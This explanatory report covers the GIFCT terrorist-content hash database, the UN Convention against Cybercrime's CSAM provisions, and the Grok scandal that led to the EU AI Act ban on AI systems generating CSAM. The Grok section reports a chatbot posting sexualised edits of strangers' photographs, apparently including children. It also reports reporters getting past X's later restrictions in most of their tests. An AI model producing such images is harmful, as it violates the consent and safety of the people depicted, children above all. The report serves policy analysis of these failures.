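The EU regulation raises the same worry about lawful material. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, warned about the risks in a 2019 legal opinion and suggested more safeguards. An hour is very little time for a host to decide whether a video is journalism, and a company that fears a fine will usually remove it. The Commission must now evaluate the regulation's effect on rights. It said in February 2026 that it would finish the evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist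 Content Online Regulation* (2026). Despite that title, the Commission has not yet decided to change the law.

### Has the bias towards Islamist groups gone?

While the UN list determined what could enter the database, Muslims and Arabic speakers were more likely than others to have lawful posts removed by mistake, because news and commentary about the listed groups can look much like the groups' propaganda.

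The changes since 2019 have made some difference. Three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Halle in Germany and Buffalo in the United States, account for 56 percent of the hashes with an incident label, but these are only about 7 percent of the whole database. GIFCT publishes the share of hashes by behaviour and attack but not by ideology, so outsiders cannot tell how uneven the rest still is.

GIFCT defends the wider rules as covering severe content on which its members broadly agree. This is probably true of most of the entries. But its members are companies, most of them American, and no legislature has approved their agreement.

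### Who runs GIFCT, and who has left

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, up from four in 2017. Seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. By November 2026 it had 44, according to GIFCT (2026). Members must ban terrorism in their public rules, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights.

X, which had helped found GIFCT as Twitter, left in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to concentrate on its own safety work. X gave up access to the database, and the other members lost an original contributor. X still had to comply with the EU's orders, which is an argument for backing a voluntary scheme with some legal duty.

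Meta's position is less clear. It loosened its moderation rules in January 2025, which prompted questions in New Zealand about the future of the Christchurch Call, but it kept terrorism among the subjects its software would look for. It also chairs GIFCT's board in 2026.

The board consists of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two members that the other companies elect each year, currently Discord and Twitch. A further elected seat is due to open. The board also provides GIFCT's operating budget. An advisory committee, most of whose members come from civil society, advises the board but has no power over it. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, six governments sit on the committee, including those of Australia, France and Canada, and a government can join only if it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promise to protect rights online. This rule keeps out governments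 likely to use the word "terrorist" against their critics, but it also means that the committee cannot represent anything close to a global agreement. GIFCT appointed a chair who had previously worked on preventing terrorism at Meta (GIFCT 2025). In November 2026 GIFCT announced a new advisory council, which it says will be more flexible and rely more on expertise. It has not said that the council will be able to overrule the companies.

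GIFCT spent $3.2 million in 2025, well under half the IWF's budget. Only about $216,000 of that went to the database and the incident protocol together, although members also pay for their own software and moderators. It took in $3.8 million that year and made membership dues compulsory to depend less on its founders. Running a shared list is cheap, but checking 408,000 items in many languages, with the context of each, would cost far more, and nobody pays for it.

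### What carried over from CSAM

| | CSAM | Terrorist content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what goes on the shared list? | Mostly analysts at hotlines | Member companies and GIFCT |
| What standard do they apply? | National criminal laws, which agree on the core | Criteria that the companies agreed |
| Is the file alone enough to judge? | Usually | Often not |
| Who checks the decision? | Often a second hotline | Other members, for about 2% of hashes |
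| Is removal compulsory? | Yes, in most countries, once the host knows | On an official order in the EU; elsewhere it depends on national law |

The companies easily copied the technology, the shared list and the practice of working with rivals, but they lacked the decades of lawmaking that gave hotline analysts a standard to apply. They wrote their own standard and have had to widen it several times. This affects people's ability to contest mistakes. Someone whose family photograph is wrongly matched as CSAM can cite a law that defines the material, while a journalist whose war footage is removed as terrorist content can usually cite only a company's terms of service.

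One kind of terrorist content, the footage killers make of their own attacks, comes close to CSAM. An analyst can recognise it from the file, very few people defend its circulation, and every copy adds to the harm done to the victims' families. But it can also be news or evidence. Hashes from such attacks make up about an eighth of GIFCT's database, and most of the rest is labelled as glorification, the category people agree on least. If governments had begun with attackers' footage alone, they might have agreed on a narrower ban that more of them could sign.

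## The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Governments also argued about abuse material and extremist content while negotiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Russia, which proposed the treaty, wanted it to punish extremism and other political offences. The final text deals mainly with hacking and fraud, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is one of the few kinds of content it criminalizes. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, with a procedure for adding offences later. That makes it the most direct test so far of the first-clause idea, in which states begin an agreement with a ban they all accept and add harder subjects afterwards.

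### How a Russian proposal became a narrower treaty

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, but never signed it. Alexander Seger, who used to run the treaty's secretariat, has maintained that Russian officials misread one article as a threat to their sovereignty, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

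Russia then drafted a replacement, which it presented in July 2016 at a meeting of security-service chiefs in St Petersburg. It gave the UN a public text in October 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian resolution that set up a committee to write a convention on the use of information and communications technologies "for criminal purposes". That wording could cover almost any crime in which the offender used a phone.

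Russia gave the committee a new draft in July 2021. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression charity, objected that the draft's provisions were blunt and vague and left critical terms undefined. Russia's concept note *Countering the use of information and communications technologies* replied to such critics that the countries opposing international rules on terrorist and extremist content had very detailed rules of their own. That was a fair point, but those countries can still define terrorism differently. China proposed an offence of spreading false information, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'*.

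Neither government got these offences into the treaty. According to Just Security, Russia, China, Iran and India pressed for a long list of additional crimes, but a coalition of democratic countries largely determined the outcome. Members of the Budapest Convention took an active part in the negotiations and drew on its framework, so the two treaties are compatible.

The final text lists eleven offences. Seven concern computers and data, including illegal access, forgery and fraud, and one concerns laundering the proceeds. The other three are CSAM, grooming, and sharing intimate images without consent. Terrorism appears only indirectly, through Article 4, which requires states to ensure that crimes under other UN treaties they have joined are also crimes when committed by computer. Article 4 does not create new offences under the convention.

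Even the convention's title was a compromise. Some states wanted "cybercrime" and others wanted Russia's longer phrase, so the convention has a short title and a 28-word subtitle.

The ban on CSAM probably survived the negotiations because it already existed in three treaties and most national laws. Countries had no shared law on extremism or false information, and eight years of Russian effort did not produce one.

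### What Article 14 makes a crime

Article 14 applies to conduct that is intentional and "without right". The full wording is in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), which reproduces the treaty. States must make it a crime to:

- produce, offer, sell, distribute, display or otherwise make CSAM available through a computer system;
- solicit, procure or access it through a computer system;
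- possess or control it on a computer or other storage medium.

The article also covers financing these acts, though the committee's chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, described that part as optional.

The definition must include visual material and may include text and sound. It covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under 18 taking part in real or simulated sexual activity or present during it, material that shows a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes, and sexual material in which a child suffers torture or cruel treatment.

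Article 14 treats photographs of real abuse more strictly than the older treaties do. It requires states to punish private possession and online access and fixes the age limit at 18, whereas each older treaty leaves at least one of these optional.

The age limit was one of the hardest points to negotiate. Some states wanted to define a child as the Convention on the Rights of the Child does, which would let a country set adulthood below 18. The chair removed the general definition of "child" from the treaty and wrote "under 18" into Article 14 alone. *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2024) gives her reasons. If a country set adulthood at 16, a website there could lawfully host sexual images of 16-year-olds and show them worldwide, and the country would have no duty to help foreign police investigate.

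The words **"without right"** let a state exempt people who handle the material for a legitimate reason. Several governments thought the words created a loophole, because nobody could ever have a right to do any of the listed things. They argued that the word "intentionally" and ordinary principles of criminal law already protected the police. A large majority disagreed. An AI-generated summary of one session on Digital Watch, a site that monitors digital diplomacy, records the argument that without the phrase, investigators, prosecutors and judges would risk prosecution for doing their jobs.

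The chair's notes add doctors, scientists and artists to the list of people who may have legitimate reasons, and say that courts would decide whether someone had abused a professional privilege. The phrase also matters to hotlines, whose analysts view illegal images for their work, but it does not protect them automatically because each country decides who has the right.

**Existing persons and visual depictions.** Paragraph 3 lets a state limit the crime to material that shows or describes "an existing person", or to material that visually depicts the abuse. A state can use the first option to exclude drawings and computer-generated pictures of children who do not exist, and the second to exclude text and sound.

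Neither option lets a state exclude photographs or films of real abuse. On a plain reading, the first option does not let a state exclude AI-altered pictures of a real child either, since they still represent an existing person. Fully synthetic images are covered only where a state declines the first option.

The chair preferred options in the text to reservations like those the Budapest Convention allows, because she feared that inviting reservations would produce more of them. The options limit each state to two known exceptions, but Article 14 does not require a state to announce that it has used one. Anyone can look up which countries opted out of part of the Budapest definition, but finding out which have narrowed the UN definition may require reading each country's criminal code.

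**Young people's own images.** Paragraph 4 also lets a state decline to punish children for material they make of themselves. A state may also exempt material that people make, send or keep by consent, if the conduct shown is legal under national law and the material remains private to those involved. UN children's rights bodies had asked for such exceptions so that a teenager who sends a picture to a partner is not treated as a sex offender.

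*New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens Door to Pedophilia and Legalizes Child Sexting*, published by the socially conservative advocacy group C-Fam, objects that the second exclusion could cover images exchanged between an adult and a child above the age of consent. This is correct on the wording, since the paragraph sets no limit on the partner's age. The headline is wrong, however, because the convention legalises nothing. It sets minimum requirements, and Article 59 lets any state adopt stricter laws.

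Article 16 requires states to punish people who share an adult's intimate images without consent. But it defines these images as recordings that were private when made, which seems to leave out AI-generated fakes.

Article 11, on tools, leaves a larger gap for AI. Like its counterpart in the Budapest Convention, it covers programs for hacking but not programs for generating abuse material, even though negotiators worked on it from 2022 to 2024, when image generators were already in wide use.

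### The votes of August 2024

The committee failed to finish its work in February 2024 and met again in New York from 29 July to 9 August. On 8 August the chair proposed approving the text by consensus. Iran objected and asked for votes on deleting seven passages, joined on one of them by the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It lost all seven. Two of the votes concerned Article 16, and the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) gives these results for the others:

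| Passage that Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 6(2): the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 14(1): the words "and without right" | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3): the options to limit the definition of CSAM | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| Article 24: safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
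| Article 40(22): the right to refuse help with discriminatory or political prosecutions | 25 | 109 | 17 |

The proposal to delete the options in Article 14(3) failed by 51 votes to 94, with 10 abstentions, according to the official count. C-Fam reported 51 to 91. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, South Africa and Ecuador were among those who wanted to delete the options. The United States, the EU's member states, Japan, India and Brazil were among those who wanted to keep them. Nobody called a vote on the exclusions for young people's own images.

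Iran's *Explanation of Position* (2024) gives two reasons for removing the options. The first is that material without a real child normalises abuse and encourages people to commit it, so the distinction between real and unreal material is artificial. The second is that the options conflict with the Optional Protocol, which contains no such exceptions. The Congolese delegate also made the second point, according to C-Fam, and a Russian delegate asked, "whose rights are we protecting, those of criminals or the victims?"

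The first reason is the view that the Budapest drafters took in 2001, so Iran was defending a position with a long European history. The second reason is only partly right. The Optional Protocol has no exception for children who do not exist, but it does not clearly cover them either.

Japan led the argument on the other side, saying that unreal material does not directly infringe the rights of real children. Germany and Peru gave a similar reason for their opt-outs from the older treaties. The American vote surprised C-Fam because the United States had promoted the Optional Protocol's strict standard. The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, which protects some images made without real children, probably explains the vote. Without the option, the United States would have needed a reservation to join.

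These votes weaken the idea that agreement on CSAM makes a treaty easier to negotiate. The vote on the definition of CSAM was the closest of the seven. Both sides wanted to ban images of real abuse, but they disagreed about how far the crime should extend, and the 51 states wanted a wider ban.

Fewer than half of the 51 voted to delete the human-rights clause, and Ecuador, Ghana and South Africa voted to keep it, so the 51 should not be treated as a bloc hostile to human rights. Iran won far more support when it spoke about children than when it tried to remove safeguards. The committee then approved the whole text without a vote.

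### Narrow crimes and wide powers

Most objections to the convention concern its police powers, which cover much more than the crimes it lists. Under Article 3, the convention also governs the collection and sharing of electronic evidence for criminal investigations more generally, and Article 2 defines a "serious crime" as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. States can therefore use the convention to seek evidence of serious crimes that have nothing to do with hacking or CSAM.

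If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, its police could use the convention to ask another country for the account records of an exile who had mocked him. The UN's 2000 convention against organised crime uses the same four-year threshold, but it applies only to cross-border offences by organised groups seeking material benefit. The chair's notes acknowledge that several delegations worried about how broad the new scope was, and that no UN treaty had gone so far on this point.

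Parties must also be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, themselves or through service providers, but Meduza points out that they do not have to store everyone's communications. The Budapest Convention also requires interception powers.

In *The final call*, a report on the last session written for a research network on organised crime, Walker and Oliveira (2024) say that most of the outside groups following the talks feared autocratic governments would misuse the treaty to obtain data for repression. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, urged governments to vote against it in the General Assembly. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) questions the need for a new treaty when any government with adequate protections in its own law could join the Budapest Convention. It also argues that democracies were wrong to think they could limit the project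 by taking part.

*The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, goes further and warns that Russia could force the United States to assist its repression. This overstates the danger, because the convention does not bind countries that have not joined, and even members may refuse a request if they have good reason to think its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

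In reply, defenders cite that right of refusal, the human-rights clause and the safeguards in Article 24. The United States, Canada, Australia and others insisted during the talks that a broad scope needed matching safeguards, according to Digital Watch, and the committee voted by more than four to one to keep all three. Defenders can also point out that the Budapest Convention lets its members share electronic evidence of any crime, which on paper is broader than the UN convention.

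The main difference between the two treaties is their membership. Safeguards work when the state receiving a request wants to apply them, but two repressive governments have no reason to refuse each other's requests. Iran has said that it will interpret the convention according to its own laws and religious and social values. Such governments could cooperate without the convention, but it would give them a UN procedure to cite.

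On balance, the critics have the better case about scope, but the defenders are right that Russia did not get the treaty it wanted. Lawfare similarly concluded that Russia achieved a diplomatic success but did not get the authoritarian convention it had sought.

A treaty that banned a few uses of AI could avoid this problem by limiting its investigative powers to those uses. It would attract fewer members, however, because help with evidence of ordinary crime is a major reason governments join treaties like the convention.

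### Three ratifications and no agreed rules

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States has not signed. Only three countries have ratified the convention, and it needs 40 to take effect.

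Azerbaijan ratified the convention on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch government's entry for the treaty, Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Vietnam became the third country to ratify two days later, according to World and Vietnam Report's *Vietnam submits instrument of Ratification for Hanoi Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). It did so even though it had voted, unsuccessfully, to delete the options in Article 14. No country has ratified since.

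Russia is not among the three. In August, Meduza reported that Russia's parliament would receive the convention by the end of 2026, and that Russia, which initiated the treaty, would attach reservations because it does not accept every provision.

The Optional Protocol, which deals only with offences against children, needed just ten ratifications to take effect and did so less than two years after its adoption. The cybercrime convention has three ratifications after almost the same time. Countries may need longer to adapt their laws on police powers and evidence than to ban abuse material. If so, putting a ban that everyone supports into a broader treaty delays the ban.

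Governments also have not agreed on how to run the convention's meetings. In January 2026 the committee met to draft rules of procedure for the Conference of the States Parties, the body of member governments that will oversee the treaty. The talks failed over Rules 16 and 17, on the participation of charities, companies and other outsiders, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

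The disputed points include how long an observer's accreditation should last, when observers may speak, and whether they may mention the situation in a particular country. The last point matters most for the surveillance objection, because an organisation that may not name a country cannot report that that country's police are using the convention against journalists. Mexico's proposed compromise became the basis for further talks, and informal discussions have continued since January.

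### What governments want to add

When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also told the committee to negotiate a protocol, a supplementary treaty that could cover "additional criminal offences". The first ten-day session is due in Vienna in January 2027. The views governments submitted between June and September 2026 contain two opposing ideas of what the protocol should be. The table draws on Anjum and Abdalla and, for the United States, on Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

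| Government | Position on a protocol |
| --- | --- |
| Russia | A full draft covering terrorism, extremism, public disorder, statements about history, drug and arms trafficking, incitement to suicide and criminal uses of AI, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts and wider surveillance and undercover powers |
| China | New offences on terrorism, extortion, online gambling, prohibited goods, intellectual property and the deliberate spreading of false information with AI; liability for some service providers |
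| European Union | Assess the evidence for gaps first; then add only clearly defined offences specific to cybercrime |
| Norway | No new offence where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act, or where existing treaties already cover it |
| United Kingdom | Add something only if both this convention and other international agreements leave a real gap |
| United States | Too early; decide whether a protocol is needed before discussing what goes in it |

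Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador take positions between these groups. They broadly support a protocol with a limited scope, and Brazil warned against including offences that lack enough international agreement.

The Russian and Chinese lists revive much of what the two governments failed to get before 2024. China's list again includes an offence of spreading false information, this time with AI added. Russian prosecutors have also asked for definitions relating to AI, according to *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. An offence of spreading falsehoods with AI depends on who decides what is false, so it has the same weakness as an undefined ban on terrorist content. As a rule about speech, it would also not address an AI system that helped people attack a power grid, or one that its developer could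 not control.

Anjum and Abdalla object that the convention's wording is technology-neutral, so using AI to commit an act does not make it a new kind of crime. They argue that governments should first identify conduct that existing law misses. This argument is persuasive for fraud and hacking, and the British and Norwegian tests would put it into practice.

Supplying tools built to generate CSAM is at least one candidate for a new offence, since the convention does not cover it. It would probably pass Norway's test, because image generators have changed the scale of the problem, and a proposal limited to such tools would need no agreement on extremism or truth. None of the AI offences in the Russian and Chinese submissions, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, is clearly aimed at these tools. China's plan for service providers comes closest. It would make firms that supply technical support,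 advertising or payment services potentially liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using them. The "should have known" standard would cover careless suppliers, which the present convention does not, but because the plan applies to so many crimes, it would also push companies to cut off lawful customers.

The Conference of the States Parties cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has at least 60 parties, and it now has three. The Conference must then try to reach consensus, and if that fails, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

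These rules protect governments that dislike Russia's list, but only if enough of them ratify. With 60 parties voting, 21 could block a protocol. The EU members that have signed, plus Australia, Canada and Britain, number about 21. If they all stay out because they consider the convention too broad, they will have no vote on protocols that would broaden it, and a protocol on extremism could be adopted under the UN's name with few democracies involved.

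## AI-generated abuse images: Grok and the EU ban on AI systems

The UN convention makes it a crime to produce or share CSAM, but it does not cover supplying the tools that generate it. Those tools improved quickly while governments were negotiating the convention, and some governments now regulate the AI systems themselves. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

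### What the IWF's figures measure

The IWF counts images that its analysts came across, judged illegal under British law and recognised as AI-made. It does not estimate how many exist, and its different measures moved in different directions in 2025:

| IWF measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
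| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Images only | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The reports come from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the videos and the combined total for 2025 from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), and the images for 2025 from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The approximate figures for 2024 follow from the 14 percent increase in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025. The 6,310 images found in the first half of 2026 then look partly like a recovery from a low year, although half a year has nearly matched the whole of 2024. (The IWF's two totals for 2025, 4,512 and 4,586, differ by less than 2 percent.)

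The new count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so it also leaves out video, which grew most in 2025.

Counts of AI-generated abuse images depend heavily on where analysts look. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* cites an IWF report of 3,512 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. Searching one more forum could therefore change a year's total by thousands.

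Analysts must also recognise an image as AI-generated, which is getting harder. AI images used to look overly polished, but the IWF reports that many in 2025 were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Sometimes an analyst can tell only because they know the victim and know the scene never took place. The IWF probably counts some AI images as photographs, which would make the official share of about 1 percent (4,586 of 449,298 illegal images in 2025) too low. The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of children, since one person can generate a large set showing the same child.

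Reports from children themselves give a smaller figure, but one closer to the harm done to identifiable children. Report Remove is a British service through which under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been edited without AI, and many children will not know that the service exists.

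### What Grok let people do

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, including photographs that other people had posted. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or see-through clothes, and Grok then posted the result publicly without that person's consent.

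Apps that "undress" people had existed for years, but users had to look for them and often pay. Grok offered something similar for free on a network with hundreds of millions of users. Its results were also public, so outsiders could count them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok's account had posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI software to sort them. About 65 percent were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million across the full set. In 101 of the sampled images, the sexualised person appeared to be a child, which implies roughly 23,300 such images in total.

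Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The group also had to guess ages from the pictures, which adds at least as much uncertainty. It did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not say how many images were sexualised to begin with or how many of the people shown had consented.

The New York Times found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images, a lower total over a slightly shorter period. AI Forensics, a research group in Paris, examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and found that about 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is about four times the campaign group's 0.5 percent, but it includes images that were not sexualised.

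None of these researchers tested whether the images were illegal. An image of a 15-year-old in a bikini may be sexualised without meeting a country's legal definition of CSAM. The IWF, which applies a legal test, said in January that it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok. The estimate of 23,300 images in eleven days is nearly four times the IWF's count for the following half-year, but because the two counts used different criteria, the difference is weak evidence of which source of images was larger.

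### Seven weeks of separate responses

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about Grok |
| 2 January | France | Ministers referred the images to prosecutors |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | X | Limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers |
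| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California | The attorney general opened an investigation |
| 14 January | X | Said Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act |
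| 3 February | France | Police searched X's offices in Paris |
| 17 February | Ireland | The data-protection authority opened an inquiry |

Governments acted quickly but separately. Each used its own law, such as a power to block websites, a law on platforms, privacy rules or criminal procedure. Although the Commission acted for 27 countries at once and Europol helped French police, the first broad joint response came in late February, when about sixty privacy authorities published a statement on AI-generated images. X had already changed the tool by then. Neither the treaties on CSAM nor the hotline network as a group played a visible part.

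Musk at first held users responsible, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The British prime minister's office called the 9 January limit to paying subscribers insulting to victims. On the same day, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Five days later, X announced the wider restriction.

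No regulator had yet fined X over the images, so the company was responding to threats. The most serious were probably those that could cut it off from its customers, since two countries had already blocked Grok and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The dates don't show which threat mattered most, but X's announcement is more informative. X said it would block the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this was illegal, so national laws determined what users in each country could make.

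The restriction worked badly at first. Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and got sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and from 29 of 43 later in the month. In many of these requests, they told Grok that the person did not consent. The photographs showed adults, so the tests did not measure Grok's protections for children.

### The EU bans the system as well as the image

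The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, but its original list of bans did not mention CSAM. After the Grok case, Belgium's digital minister was among the supporters of what people called the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Negotiators agreed on the amendment in May, and it became law in July as part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It has applied since 2 December 2026.

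The EU had a binding rule eleven months after the scandal, while half the world's countries took sixteen years or more to pass adequate CSAM laws. The EU could move quickly because it only had to add two points to an existing list.

The order of events fits poorly with the idea of making a CSAM ban the first clause. The EU banned several contested practices first and added AI-generated CSAM, which everybody condemns, nearly two years later. The regulation that added it also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, some by sixteen months, so agreement on CSAM did not stop lawmakers from delaying the harder parts.

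The new Article 5(1)(bb) bans supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates CSAM, as an EU directive of 2011 defines it. A companion point bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Taken literally, the wording on CSAM could cover almost any image generator, so Article 5(1a) limits it. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two cases:

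- **Purpose.** The system is intended to produce the material.
- **Missing safeguards.** Producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The safeguards rule goes beyond the treaties, under which a careless developer who intends no abuse commits no offence. It concerns a system's design, training and capabilities, and applies before anyone has made an illegal image.

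A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" them, which sounds stricter. Courts give the article more weight than the recital, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

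The AI Act bans deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work, only from using it for the purpose of making the material. An employee who gets an illegal image by accident does not break this ban, and neither does a business that makes lawful pictures with a badly protected system. The Act does not cover purely personal use, so someone who makes abuse images at home for private use falls under national criminal law instead.

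The ban has an exception wherever national law recognises a "without right" defence, the same phrase that governments fought over at the UN. The European Parliament and Council mention police work and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as legitimate activities. But a company may be able to test its safeguards directly in one member state and not in another, because the exception depends on national law.

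*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €3.5 billion, while a one-person "undressing" site with a turnover of €300,000 could owe at most €21,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which matters more to a business that small than the fine does.

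According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used in the EU. Despite this broad scope, an anonymous operator with no office, staff or bank account in Europe can ignore a fine.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national authorities are the main enforcers. But the Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility when one company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

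Some EU countries were not ready to enforce the ban on 2 December. A week earlier, 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. The Belgian parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law, although the country's minister had supported the amendment. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are also still a draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 8 January 2027.

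### How the test would apply to a clothing app

Suppose that a Canadian company with 40 employees and a turnover of €20 million sells an app that shows how clothes would look on a person in a photograph. It is available in European app stores. A regulator with the legal right to test it finds that ordinary requests involving photographs of children often produce illegal images. The regulator could reason as follows:

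1. **Does the Act apply?** Yes, because the company sells the app in the EU.
2. **Is the app intended to make CSAM?** No. The company designed and advertised it for trying on clothes.
3. **Is the outcome foreseeable and reproducible?** Probably. The app alters clothing on photographs of real people, and after Grok no developer can claim to be surprised by how some users treat such a feature. Similar requests also give similar results, with no change to the software.
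4. **Are the safeguards adequate?** No. The app blocks a list of words and does nothing else, while comparable products also check the finished picture and suspend users who repeatedly ask for illegal images.

The app is therefore banned until the company improves it, and the maximum fine is €1.4 million.

Suppose the company adds those checks and the app processes a million pictures a day. If one request in ten million still produces an illegal image, the app makes one every ten days. At one in 100,000, it makes ten a day. The Act does not specify which of these rates counts as reliable prevention. The regulator would have to compare the app with its competitors, so the required standard should rise as safeguards improve. A court may find it hard to apply a changing standard, but a fixed number would soon be out of date.

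If a customer deliberately gets past the new checks, the company does not automatically break the rule, but it must respond to misuse that it observes or learns about. If another firm retrained the underlying model to produce abuse images and sold the result, that firm would be the provider of a system intended for CSAM, and the purpose rule would apply to it whatever safeguards the Canadian company had used.

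### British and American laws

Britain also acted against tools, but through criminal law. In February 2025 the government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", according to IWF. The penalty is up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). A separate measure covers guides on using AI for abuse.

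| | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(bb) | UK image-generator offence | US Take It Down Act (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must obey it? | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Anyone | People who publish intimate images; platforms that host them |
| Does it cover a general tool with weak safeguards? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it cover images of children who do not exist? | Yes, if realistic | Yes | No |
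| Main penalty | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Up to five years in prison | Up to three years in prison if the person shown is a minor; regulatory action against platforms |

Unlike the AI Act, the British offence covers a person who keeps an adapted model at home. But it applies only to tools made for abuse, so a company that releases a powerful general image generator with poor safeguards commits no offence. The IWF points out that British law also does not require companies to test whether their models can generate abuse images before release, or to share the results if they do.

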